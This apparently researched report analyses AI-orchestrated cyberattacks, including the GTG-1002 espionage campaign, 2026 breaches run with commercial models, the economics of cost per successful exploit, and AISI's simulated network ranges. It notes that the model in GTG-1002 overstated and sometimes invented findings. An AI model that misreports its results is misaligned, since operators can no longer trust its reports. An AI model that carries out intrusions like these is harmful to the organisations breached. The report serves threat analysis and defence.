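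In a shorter summary, Anthropic puts the number of critical decisions at perhaps four to six per target. In one example from the full report, finding and exploiting a weakness took one to four hours of the model's time and two to ten minutes of a person's. In another, extracting data from a database took two to six hours of the model's time and five to twenty minutes of a person's.

The person's work took up about 3 to 5 per cent of the time in these examples. Anthropic estimates that people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort, so its estimate must either include work outside the examples or measure something other than time. The company inferred the model's share from the pace of activity, the volume of requests and patterns of use, but it didn't publish the calculation. Anthropic's estimate is best read as a rough description of who issued the commands.

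Anthropic called this the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". Klein was more cautious, telling CyberScoop that the operation was not fully automatic, because it still needed a human operator. After surveying a target, for instance, the model couldn't attack until a person had reviewed the results. In Kouremetis and colleagues' terms, individual stages were autonomous operation, but the campaign as a whole was closer to co-orchestration.

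### What the operators had to supply

The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent covers only the attacks, not the preparation for them. The operators had to build the automation software, set up servers, connect the model to its tools and make sure the parts worked together. Klein called building this framework "the hardest part of this entire system" and the part that took intensive human work. Once it existed, an operator could start an attack by entering a target and pressing a button.

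The human share of the labour therefore depends on how often the group could reuse the framework. Suppose that each of 30 targets takes 50 hours of tactical work and people do 15 per cent of it, or 225 of 1,500 hours. If people also spent 1,000 hours building the framework, their share of all the work rises to 49 per cent. Across 300 targets, it would be about 20 per cent. These hours are only an illustration, because Anthropic gave no figure for the construction work. But a group that planned a single attack would have had little reason to build such a framework.

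The hacking tools cost much less because the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and developed little malware of its own. Its custom engineering went into connecting these tools to the model. A group with modest means could obtain the same tools but might not know how to combine them.

The engineering was the hardest part of the 2025 campaign, but it has since become much easier to obtain. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that free agent frameworks reproduced much of the same scaffolding, and that several groups had used them or their derivatives. As the Incalmo experiment showed, a free copy may still need adapting before it works reliably on a new network.

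People also set the campaign's purpose. They had to know which organisations mattered to the sponsor, which stolen documents were worth keeping and what to do with the access afterwards. An intelligence service already has staff for this, so the operation's budget would hardly show these costs. A newcomer would have to acquire the knowledge and find a use for the results.

### What the group gained

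The best-documented gain is that one person could supervise many tasks at once. The model kept separate records for each target and could resume an operation after several days without anyone reconstructing its progress. On Anthropic's timings, an operator who did nothing else could approve the output of about 18 to 30 tasks running in parallel. Klein's estimate was lower, at a team of about ten to do the same work without the model.

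That estimate is an investigator's judgement, since there was no comparison group. It also uses manual work as the baseline. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that outsiders didn't yet know which tasks AI had accelerated and which the group could have done with standard tools. Scanning many networks at once, for example, didn't need a language model. Interpreting the results, choosing the next step and sorting stolen documents are harder to automate without one, so the model probably helped most with those tasks.

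Anthropic also cites the speed of the model's requests as evidence of autonomy. Its summary originally gave the peak as thousands of requests per second, but the company corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. The lower rate is still too fast for a person typing commands, which supports the claim that software was running the attack. The speed is weaker evidence of uplift, because ordinary scanners are also fast and many quick requests may achieve nothing.

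It is unknown whether the model raised the group's chance of success. A well-resourced state group might have breached the same handful of organisations without AI by using more people or taking more time. The main benefit for such a group may have been that it could attempt 30 targets with the staff it would normally need for a few. This is throughput uplift, as Rodriguez and colleagues use the term.

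### Invented findings and the cost of checking them

The model frequently overstated its results and occasionally made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything it reported. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, and Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* concludes that the checking slowed the campaign.

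Anthropic didn't publish an error rate, so the time needed to check the model's output for errors is hard to estimate. It would also have varied with the kind of error. An operator can quickly check whether a password works, and software can do most of that checking. Judging whether a document is secret, or whether the model has reached the system it describes, requires expertise in the subject. If the model reported 40 discoveries and each took an expert 15 minutes to assess, the review would take ten hours, far more than the few minutes that approval took in Anthropic's examples.

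Undetected errors could hurt the operation more than the work of checking for them. A false report of success might lead the group to abandon a target too early, and a made-up discovery might lead it further into a network and expose it. False findings were still common a year later in Yu and colleagues' study, even with experienced people in charge.

### The dispute over Anthropic's evidence

Nearly everything known about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic, whose model the group used. Anthropic had the best view of what the model did because it could read the accounts' records. It also had an interest in how people understood the case. Its report showed that criminals and spies could misuse Claude, which is bad publicity, but it also presented Claude as highly capable and "crucial for cyber defense".

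Security researchers complained first about the lack of technical evidence. Anthropic's report had no indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, which reports of this kind usually include so that other organisations can look for them on their own networks. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that it contained nothing a defender could act on, and a security specialist known as djnn wrote in a blog post, quoted in The Stack, that little of the information was verifiable. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other partners, but hadn't wanted to release them publicly. Private sharing could help those partners defend themselves, but it doesn't let independent researchers test the account.

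Djnn also complained that Anthropic hadn't listed the group's techniques according to MITRE ATT&CK. Anthropic partly addressed this in June 2026 by reporting that GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques across 13 of the catalogue's 14 tactics. It added that the model had exploited a flaw in a public web server, moved through the victim's cloud systems and prepared tens of thousands of internal records for removal. A person then directed the final download. These details make the account more specific, but they also come from Anthropic.

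Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all off the shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic agreed that the tools were common but claimed that the way the group coordinated them was new. An analysis in Lawfare found the use of open-source tools unsurprising. The objection matters for estimates of damage, because an organisation that can detect a familiar tool may detect it whether a person or a model is running it. But it doesn't count against the claim that the model saved labour, and an attack that needs only common tools is easier for others to copy.

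Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta was a leading developer of open-weight models at the time, so both companies had a stake in the dispute, but that doesn't settle whether the events took place.

The doubts about autonomy are harder to dismiss. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, reported that many people in the security industry found AI's role unclear. Easterly wanted to know how often people had intervened and how reliable the model's output was. Anthropic answered the first question only approximately and the second hardly at all. Outsiders would need the prompts, or at least a count of them, to tell whether the operators made five decisions per target or corrected the model every few minutes.

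Later incidents have made it fairly clear that an attacker can run a large intrusion by combining a model with tools in this way. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) contrasts the disputed GTG-1002 disclosure with a breach of Mexican government agencies that began a few weeks afterwards. The attacker in that breach used a similar setup, and investigators recovered the records from the attacker's own servers. Anthropic is still the only source for the exact share of the work that Claude did for GTG-1002.

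### How unusual the campaign was

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, compare GTG-1002 with other misuse of Claude. They analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score out of 100 with three parts:

- Threat, worth up to 35 points, covers the user's intent, technical skill, efforts to avoid detection and any links to known groups.
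- The model's contribution, also worth up to 35, covers how far the model could enable the harm and how much the user's way of accessing it allowed for automation.
- Impact, worth up to 30, covers the actual or potential consequences.

GTG-1002 scored 100, the maximum on every part, while the average was 46.8. Most users wanted help with preparation. About 69 per cent used the model to help develop tools, mostly malware. Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement, and their average score was 56.4. Misuse like GTG-1002's was therefore rare in this period, even among users Anthropic had already identified as malicious.

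The proportion of users with a medium score or higher rose from about 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Activity also shifted modestly towards work inside victims' networks. For instance, requests for help with mapping accounts rose by 8.9 per cent between the two halves, while requests for help with developing tools fell by 12 per cent.

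The number of techniques a user asked about predicted the score poorly. GTG-1002 asked about 30, more than the median of 16, but several low-risk users asked about more than 30. Technical skill was also a weak predictor. Its correlation with the score, excluding the points for skill, was 0.28, so it accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation. Guru and colleagues conclude that how an attacker links the stages together now matters more than skill.

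That conclusion needs some caution because Claude graded the users' skill from their prompts and use of tools, and an expert who wrote short, careless prompts might have looked like a beginner. The score also doesn't measure uplift, since it has no baseline. A state group that would have succeeded anyway could still get the highest scores for intent and impact. Other developers may see different users, and Google keeps its own catalogue of attempted misuse.

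By September 2026, Anthropic had found GTG-1002's method in use among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. The method is therefore no longer limited to one well-funded group. Anthropic presented these cases as the most notable, not as typical misuse, so they don't establish what proportion of attackers use the method.

### Less skilled attackers in 2026

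*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, gives the clearest account of how such help benefits an attacker with limited skill. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker, whose own skill AWS judged to be low to medium, used at least two commercial AI services to write tools, plan attacks and produce reports.

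The firewalls' owners had left the login pages open to the internet and protected them with weak passwords, so the attacker didn't need to exploit any flaw in the product. At several organisations the attacker then obtained complete databases of account credentials. But almost everything the attacker tried beyond the simplest, automated route failed. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when a system differed from the plan. After meeting stronger defences, the attacker moved on to other victims.

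AWS learned most of this because the attacker had left plans, stolen credentials and source code on a publicly accessible server. The attacker's notes describe the failures, which victims' records alone might not have shown. AWS concludes that the same scale would previously have taken a much larger and more skilled team. That may be true of the collection of custom tools, but criminals were already searching the internet automatically for weak passwords, so part of the total of 600 would probably have been possible without AI.

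In the Mexican breach, which went deeper, a single operator compromised nine government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026 and took tax, civil registry and patient records, among others. The security company Gambit recovered the attacker's files, which, according to Check Point Research, recorded 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands that the AI executed in 34 sessions. On average, each prompt produced about five commands, and the operator wrote about 32 prompts per session, compared with a median of 44 interventions in Yu and colleagues' eight-hour test.

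A person was therefore steering the model often in this case, which has an unusually complete record. The number of prompts can't be compared directly with the four to six decisions that Anthropic reported for each GTG-1002 target, because some prompts may only have told the model to continue. But it suggests what a count of prompts might add to Anthropic's account. Gambit also had a commercial interest. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* notes that the company had announced $61 million in funding only a week earlier. Anthropic said that it had investigated the claims and banned the accounts.

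One of the victims was a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. The industrial security company Dragos examined the intrusion, including more than 350 files, mostly AI-generated attack scripts, and published its findings in *AI in the Breach*. The attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial control systems and hadn't set out to attack them. While surveying the office network, Claude identified a server that connected this network to the industrial equipment and flagged the server as a valuable target. The attempt to log in failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got any further.

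The model supplied this knowledge, which the operator apparently lacked. Dragos also estimates that the model cut tool development from days or weeks to hours. But the techniques were already public, and the operator still failed to get past the server's password. Nobody has identified the operator, who may have had considerable general hacking skill.

In a third case, in spring 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against 42 European political parties, media organisations and related bodies, and got into at least 14 of them. Anthropic reports that the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a model at the customer's expense. The attacker therefore left the computing bill to the keys' owners and hid among their normal activity. Estimates based on the developer's published rates can overstate what such an attacker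 pays, though finding and replacing the keys takes work.

Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) reported in October that a researcher had watched a Chinese-speaking hacker break into the websites of more than 100 companies in about two weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reports that researchers put the cost of the whole campaign at about $5,000, or at most $50 per breached company. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 websites were attacked. Most attempts therefore seem to have failed, but at about $4 per attempt, those failures hardly matter to an attacker with no particular target.

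Anthropic concluded in September that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The evidence mostly supports this for poorly defended targets, but the firewall attacker's repeated failures suggest that skill still mattered a good deal against better-defended ones, at least with the models available in early 2026. In another 2026 case, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, tracked a Chinese-speaking attacker who had the open-weight model DeepSeek find targets and start attacks without supervision, but the confirmed damage came from the attacker's manual work.

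People also control the decisions that turn access into money or intelligence. Anthropic found that they were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and profiting from them. In several of the most serious breaches in its September report, a person directed every step, so the model's share of the work is a poor measure of the harm.

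## Studies that count what each success costs

The hacker who attacked more than 1,200 websites in 2026 breached only about one in twelve, but each attempt cost about $4. A success rate doesn't measure what a success costs or what it is worth, so a low rate can look worse than it is, and a high score can mislead if it took a great deal of money to achieve. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) mention in *The Price of Progress* that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on one reasoning test, and they ask evaluators to publish what their tests cost.

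### From cost per attempt to cost per success

If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average for each success, at a running cost of *c*/*p*. One-off costs *F*, such as building a scaffold, are shared among all *n* successes:

average cost per success = *F*/*n* + *c*/*p*

Suppose System A needs no set-up and costs $2 per attempt but succeeds once in 100 attempts, while System B needs $20,000 of engineering and costs $30 per attempt but succeeds half the time. Running costs are then $200 per success for A and $60 for B. Over 10 successes, the engineering adds $2,000 to the cost of each, so A is cheaper. Over 1,000 successes, it adds $20, and B costs $80 per success against A's $200. B becomes cheaper at 143 successes. If a person also spends $10 worth of time checking each attempt, A's cost rises to $1,200 per success, and B becomes cheaper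 at 18 successes.

The formula requires the average cost of an attempt, which a few long runs can push well above the typical cost. In *MobileCybench* (2026), 500 agent runs cost $6,973, an average of $13.95 each, while the median was $10.95. The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If a system always fails against a certain kind of target, more attempts raise the cost without producing a success.

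In October 2025, in a project with Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran a GPT-5 agent in simulation on 2,849 smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. A run cost $1.22 on average, but the agent found only two contracts it could exploit, so the average cost per exploit was $1,738. The simulated revenue averaged $1,847 per exploit, which left a profit of $109 each.

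An attempt pays for itself on average if the probability of success times the value of a success exceeds the cost of the attempt. On these figures, the agent needed one success in about 1,514 runs to break even, and it managed one in about 1,425. With only two successes, the true cost per success could plausibly be anywhere from about $480 to $14,000, so the experiment doesn't establish that such a search would be profitable. There was also competition from a real attacker, who took about $1,000 by exploiting one of the flaws four days after the agent found it.

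*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attacks with a low success rate can still be profitable if the attacker can attempt them on a massive scale. This applies to a criminal who will take money from anyone, but not to a spy who wants documents from one particular ministry.

The cost of a successful run also understates the cost of finding a flaw, because it leaves out the other runs. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that a thousand runs cost just under $20,000 in total. One of them, which cost under $50, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The runs also produced several dozen other findings, so the average cost was probably a few hundred dollars per finding.

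### Attack and defence on a fixed budget

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, compared what 16 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, achieved for a given amount of money. They tested attack with 39 capture-the-flag challenges from the public benchmark Cybench. They tested defence with 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection at a fictional company, which the models had to answer by searching security records. Models normally attempted each task three times, in most cases with a limit of $2.10 per run. The cost included the model's tokens and, in defence, fees for looking up outside information, but not servers, storage or the time analysts would spend reviewing the answers.

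In the main comparison of attack results, two models refused nearly everything. The other six solved 44 to 94 per cent of the challenges, at a published cost of $1.16 to $3.78 per solved challenge. These figures seem to be about three times too high, apparently because the cost of all three rounds was divided by the number of challenges solved in an average round. Claude Opus 4.8's bill was $94.58, but a single round of 39 runs, each limited to $2.10, could have cost at most about $82. Dividing the total cost by the number of successful runs in all three rounds gives roughly $0.40 to $1.30 per success.

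Attacks succeeded more often as spending rose. Kassianik and colleagues re-examined finished runs and counted only the successes that came before spending reached $0.80. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 56 per cent of the challenges in one set of runs, compared with 74 per cent on the full budget. For another model, the successes within $0.80 cost about $0.34 each, while each further success from the larger budget cost about $1.54. The average cost per success can therefore understate the cost of raising the success rate.

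Larger budgets helped less in defence than in attack. Raising one model's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 increased its defensive score only from 73.0 to 73.9 per cent of the available points. Kassianik and colleagues found that the extra money often paid for more searches after the agent had already missed the crucial record. The pattern doesn't hold for every model, since GPT-5.5 gained 6.9 percentage points from a larger budget in defence and only 2.6 in attack. The results therefore don't show that attackers can generally buy better results more easily than defenders can. The defensive scores also partly reflect memory. Given only the questions, with no records or tools, six models still earned 13 to 55 per cent of the points, probably because the answers have been public for years.

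Refusals also make the prices harder to interpret. The lowest published price, $0.42 per solved challenge, belongs to GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 106 of its 117 runs. A refusal costs almost nothing, so the price per success was low even though the model solved few challenges. Its success rate rose from 9.4 to 87.2 per cent after the testers' account passed a level of OpenAI's verification, although other conditions may have changed between the two dates. An attacker would also have to cover the cost of getting and keeping that kind of access, which token prices don't include.

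Cost also depends heavily on the scaffold. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) gave the same model ten vulnerability-finding tasks in three scaffolds. Including failed runs, the total cost ranged from $8.58 to $49.34. The cheapest scaffold solved all ten tasks and the most expensive solved five, so the cost per success differed more than elevenfold, though each scaffold ran only once per task.

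### What a vulnerability is worth

Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used these payments in *BountyBench* to put a dollar value on what agents could do. They rebuilt 25 real software systems containing 40 vulnerabilities, with bounties from $10 to $30,485. Eight agents had up to three attempts at each of three tasks: finding a vulnerability without a description, exploiting one from a description, and repairing one. Software confirmed a find mainly by checking that the agent's attack worked on the flawed version of the system and failed on a repaired one.

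| Task | Success rates of the eight agents | Total token cost | Total bounties | Total with each bounty counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 0–12.5% | $1,175 | $9,700 | $5,825 |
| Exploiting | 32.5–67.5% | $384 | – | – |
| Repairing | 35–90% | $624 | $69,508 | $14,794 |

The higher totals count a bounty once for each agent that earned it, but a company would normally pay only once. Even the lower total for finding vulnerabilities is about five times the token cost. The agents date from early 2025, so current ones would probably find more.

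But every system in the test contained a known vulnerability. Someone looking for bounties would also have to search systems with nothing to find, and such failed searches accounted for nearly all the cost in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. The figures also leave out labour. Zhang and colleagues needed up to tens of hours to add each system or task. At $50 an hour, 20 hours would cost $1,000, about eight times what the agent that found the most vulnerabilities spent on tokens for all its searches. An attacker wouldn't need to write repairs and automatic checks, as the researchers did, but might still have to build a working copy of the target.

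A bounty is also what the software's owner pays for a report, which may differ greatly from what an attacker could earn from the flaw. A flaw may be worth nothing to a criminal if few people use the program, or far more than its bounty if it opens thousands of companies to attack. Zhang and colleagues assigned no monetary value to exploitation, the task closest to an attack, because the harm is harder to quantify. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* describes a later benchmark that also scores detection partly by real rewards, in this case for auditing smart contracts.

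Cheaper discovery of vulnerabilities can also make a vulnerability less valuable to attackers, if the software's owner finds and fixes it first. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that offensive buyers, who could profit directly from scarce exploits, used to pay the most visible high prices. Language models also make it cheaper to produce clear reports and draft repairs, which defenders can use.

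### Agents and paid security testers

Researchers have often compared the cost of running an agent with a person's pay. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), a GPT-4 agent cost $4.19 per run and succeeded 42.7 per cent of the time, or $9.81 per successful hack. The paper estimates a human analyst's cost at about $80, based on an assumed salary and number of attempts. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) reports an average of $17.47 per compromised account on a test network and compares this with the $100 to $300 an hour that testing firms charge. The size of the saving is hard to judge without knowing how many accounts a professional would compromise in an hour.

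Lin and colleagues' study is more useful because agents and ten professionals worked on the same university network. In its best-known comparison, an agent cost $18 an hour and a person cost $60. That agent used the weaker of two versions of the ARTEMIS scaffold, which finished seventh, and only 6 of its 11 reported findings were valid. The version that finished second cost $59 an hour.

| | Hourly cost | Valid findings in about ten hours | Cost per valid finding |
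|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper version of ARTEMIS | $18 | 6 | $30 |
| More expensive version | $59 | 9 | $66 |
| Average professional | $60 | 6.9 | $87 |

Both versions were cheaper per valid finding than the average professional, but each ran only once, and the findings varied greatly in severity and difficulty. The agents' cost covers only payments for the models, not the time of the researcher who watched every session and could stop it at any time. Paying that researcher $30 an hour would raise the cost of the cheaper version from $18 to $48 an hour. An attacker could do without most of this supervision.

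The cost of human testers is just as uncertain. Lin and colleagues based the $60 figure on the average salary of an American tester, but paid their own participants a flat $2,000 for ten hours' work, or about $200 an hour. Attackers outside the United States may earn much less. Murray and colleagues assume that a Russian cyber professional earns $30,000 a year, or about $15 an hour, which is less than the hourly cost of even the cheaper agent. Comparisons with American pay may therefore exaggerate how much some groups would save by replacing people with agents.

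### What the published prices leave out

All of these studies include the cost of failed runs, which is the most important correction to a price per attempt, but they leave out most of the other costs of a real operation.

| | Failed runs | Operator's time | Building the scaffold | Access to targets | Detection | Turning access into money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kassianik and colleagues | Included | Omitted | Omitted | Free, on test systems | No defenders | Omitted |
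| Zhang and colleagues | Included | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted, despite long set-up work | No defenders | Bounties for finding and repairing only |
| Lin and colleagues | Included | Omitted, though staff watched every run | Omitted | Free, with the university's permission | Staff let suspicious actions through | Omitted |
| Xiao and colleagues | Included | Omitted | Omitted | Free, on simulated copies of public contracts | No defenders | Simulated takings only |
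| Carlini and colleagues | Included | Omitted, as were paid reviewers | Omitted | Free, from public source code | No defenders | Omitted |
| Lu and Chen | Included | Omitted | Omitted | Free, on test systems | No defenders | Omitted |

Checking a model's answers can cost more than running the model. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) describes a researcher who ran a model 100 times on part of the Linux operating system and got 8 runs that correctly identified a serious flaw. At five minutes per answer, checking all 100 would take more than eight hours. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of company security teams, includes the time staff spend checking a language model's output and redoing its mistakes. It finds that adopting language models is unprofitable in most of the configurations it considers. This result doesn't apply directly to attackers,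 who can tolerate more errors than a company's defenders can.

Each failure also risks detection. A system with success rate *p* fails an average of (1 − *p*)/*p* times for each success, which is 99 times for the cheap system in the example above and once for the expensive one. If the attacker loses a $500 account or server in one of every 100 failures, detection adds $495 to the cost of each success with the cheap system and $5 with the expensive one.

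For these reasons, payments to a model provider are usually a lower bound on deployment cost, including RAND's bill of less than $20 and what AISI paid for runs on its simulated networks. However, an attacker with stolen API keys pays the provider nothing, and a skilled attacker may need fewer attempts than a researcher. The bills are often so small that the price of computing probably doesn't hold most attackers back, at least from easy targets.

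### Falling prices and the costs that remain

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of reaching a fixed score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Their data don't cover hacking, but Xiao and colleagues found a similar trend there, with the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit falling by about two thirds over four generations of Claude models.

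Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because those models were larger and used more tokens for reasoning. An attacker may therefore pay far less for last year's capabilities but more for the newest model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that the extra cost of the newest models can be significant in the short run but expects it to shrink, since the price of any given level of capability drops quickly.

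Cheaper computing matters less once computing is a small part of the total cost. If a success costs $100 in computing and $400 in labour, infrastructure and losses from detection, a tenfold fall in computing prices reduces the total from $500 to $410. Another tenfold fall saves only $9 more.

Models may also reduce the labour. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that scarce expertise used to limit how many targets skilled attackers could pursue, and that models loosen this limit even when a person still directs the attack. The article gives no cost figures, but its argument fits the cases in which one operator attacked dozens of organisations. Other work can then become the limit. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in about a month, and that progress then depended on how fast people could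 verify, disclose and repair them. Attackers have to verify a flaw but need not disclose or repair it, so this limit affects defenders more.

The cost of turning access into money can grow with success. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that ransomware gangs pay about 20 per cent of each ransom to the operator of the service they use. In one of their examples, a group collects $2.1 million a year. At that rate it would owe the operator about $420,000 a year, however cheap its computing became.

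## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company networks

Most of the cost studies used short challenges, single applications or source code, but AISI has been testing whether a model can take over an entire company network. In April 2026, AISI reported that a model had become the first to complete a simulated corporate network. In November, a newer model completed a much harder network in all 12 of its runs, typically for less than $200.

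AISI previously relied on adapted public capture-the-flag challenges. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), it began building its own cyber ranges because the challenges were unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing defensive monitoring. The ranges are far more complex, but they still have nobody watching for intruders.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

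The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company with about 20 computers. An attack on it has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs, each limited to 100 million tokens. The model was still making progress as it approached that limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced more successes.

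Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The three full successes account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Much of the difference between the two models therefore came from those three runs, which matter much more than the average to an attacker who needs the whole network.

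Within weeks, a newer version of Mythos Preview did better, completing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Cooling Tower focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment. The earlier version had got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

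Zero Energy, the hardest range AISI has reported on, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate account systems for the corporate, management and research parts of the company. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and endpoint protection monitors the computers for malicious activity.

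The designers of The Last Ones deliberately left a weak route through the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the new range, Zero Energy, had no such route. The model had to find something the designers and reviewers had missed. A planted route guarantees that a search will eventually succeed, which real attackers can't count on. It also tends to consist of weaknesses the designers already understood, and a model may have learned about similar ones in training.

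Leaving out the planted route makes failure harder to interpret, because the model may be weak or the network may have no way in. Once one model has succeeded, that ambiguity largely disappears for other models tested under the same conditions.

### Results and running costs

AISI tested three OpenAI models and gave them only the objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

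| | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Twelve successes in twelve independent runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent, which is far above Mythos Preview's rate on the easier network. Because no completed run failed, the cost per attempt equals the cost per success, although a few long runs may have raised the average cost above the median.

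The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much, but the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives only the fastest time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) criticises coverage for comparing the five hours needed to pass the test with the five months needed to build it. A comparison with skilled human attackers on the same network would be more useful.

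GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than AISI had allowed for each run on The Last Ones, so greater capability rather than a larger token budget explains why it beat the harder network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar trend in separate tests, where GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same assumed price per token.

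The test dates also show that such attacks could run in parallel. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. At least six of the 12 runs took 15.4 hours or longer and none took less than 5.3, so together they took at least 124 hours. Four days is only 96 hours, so some runs must have overlapped.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The successful models might also do better with a stronger scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering them, so AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That description fits the models' technical ability on this network, but a real attacker could still do worse than the test result because several of the conditions favoured the model.

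### The missing defenders

Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and respond. The Last Ones had no defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Neither range tested whether a model could complete an attack while defenders were trying to stop it.

The absence of defenders raises the success rate and lowers the deployment cost. A model can fail and try again without losing access, and its operator doesn't have to replace blocked servers or use extra computing to stay hidden. This matters particularly in Zero Energy because the models got in by experimenting. According to Zorz, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Hours of experiments could give a monitored company many chances to notice the attack.

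Suppose defenders have a 5 per cent chance of detecting and stopping an intruder in each hour, independently of earlier hours. A model that needs 5.3 hours would remain undetected about 76 per cent of the time, one that needs 15.4 hours about 45 per cent, and one that needs 42.6 hours about 11 per cent. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved the range every time they finished, but on these assumptions GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed about four times as often against a defended network because it is faster.

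Even then, GPT-6.2 Astra's computing costs would average at most about $370 per success, because a stopped run costs no more than a finished one. The main harm to an attacker who is detected may be losing the target, especially for a spy who wants one company's research.

How much defenders would change the result depends on how good they are. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports on authorised attacks by the US cybersecurity agency CISA on two real organisations. The testers gained control of a whole network domain in both, and only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organisations are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a simulated network without an effective defender can resemble a real one.

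Automated defenders might respond more consistently. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, by Alias Robotics, which sells defensive AI, reports that the company's software cut AI attackers' success rate to between 0 and 55 per cent by changing the network's rules during an attack. That range is wide, and a defence that still lets half the attacks through would do little against an attacker who can repeat them.

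AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring, endpoint protection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy had only endpoint protection. Recording when each run set off its first serious alert would be an easy first step towards the other two. If most runs did so in the first hour, a company would have some reason for confidence if its staff respond to alerts within two hours, but not if they review them weekly.

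### The unintended access and other features of the test

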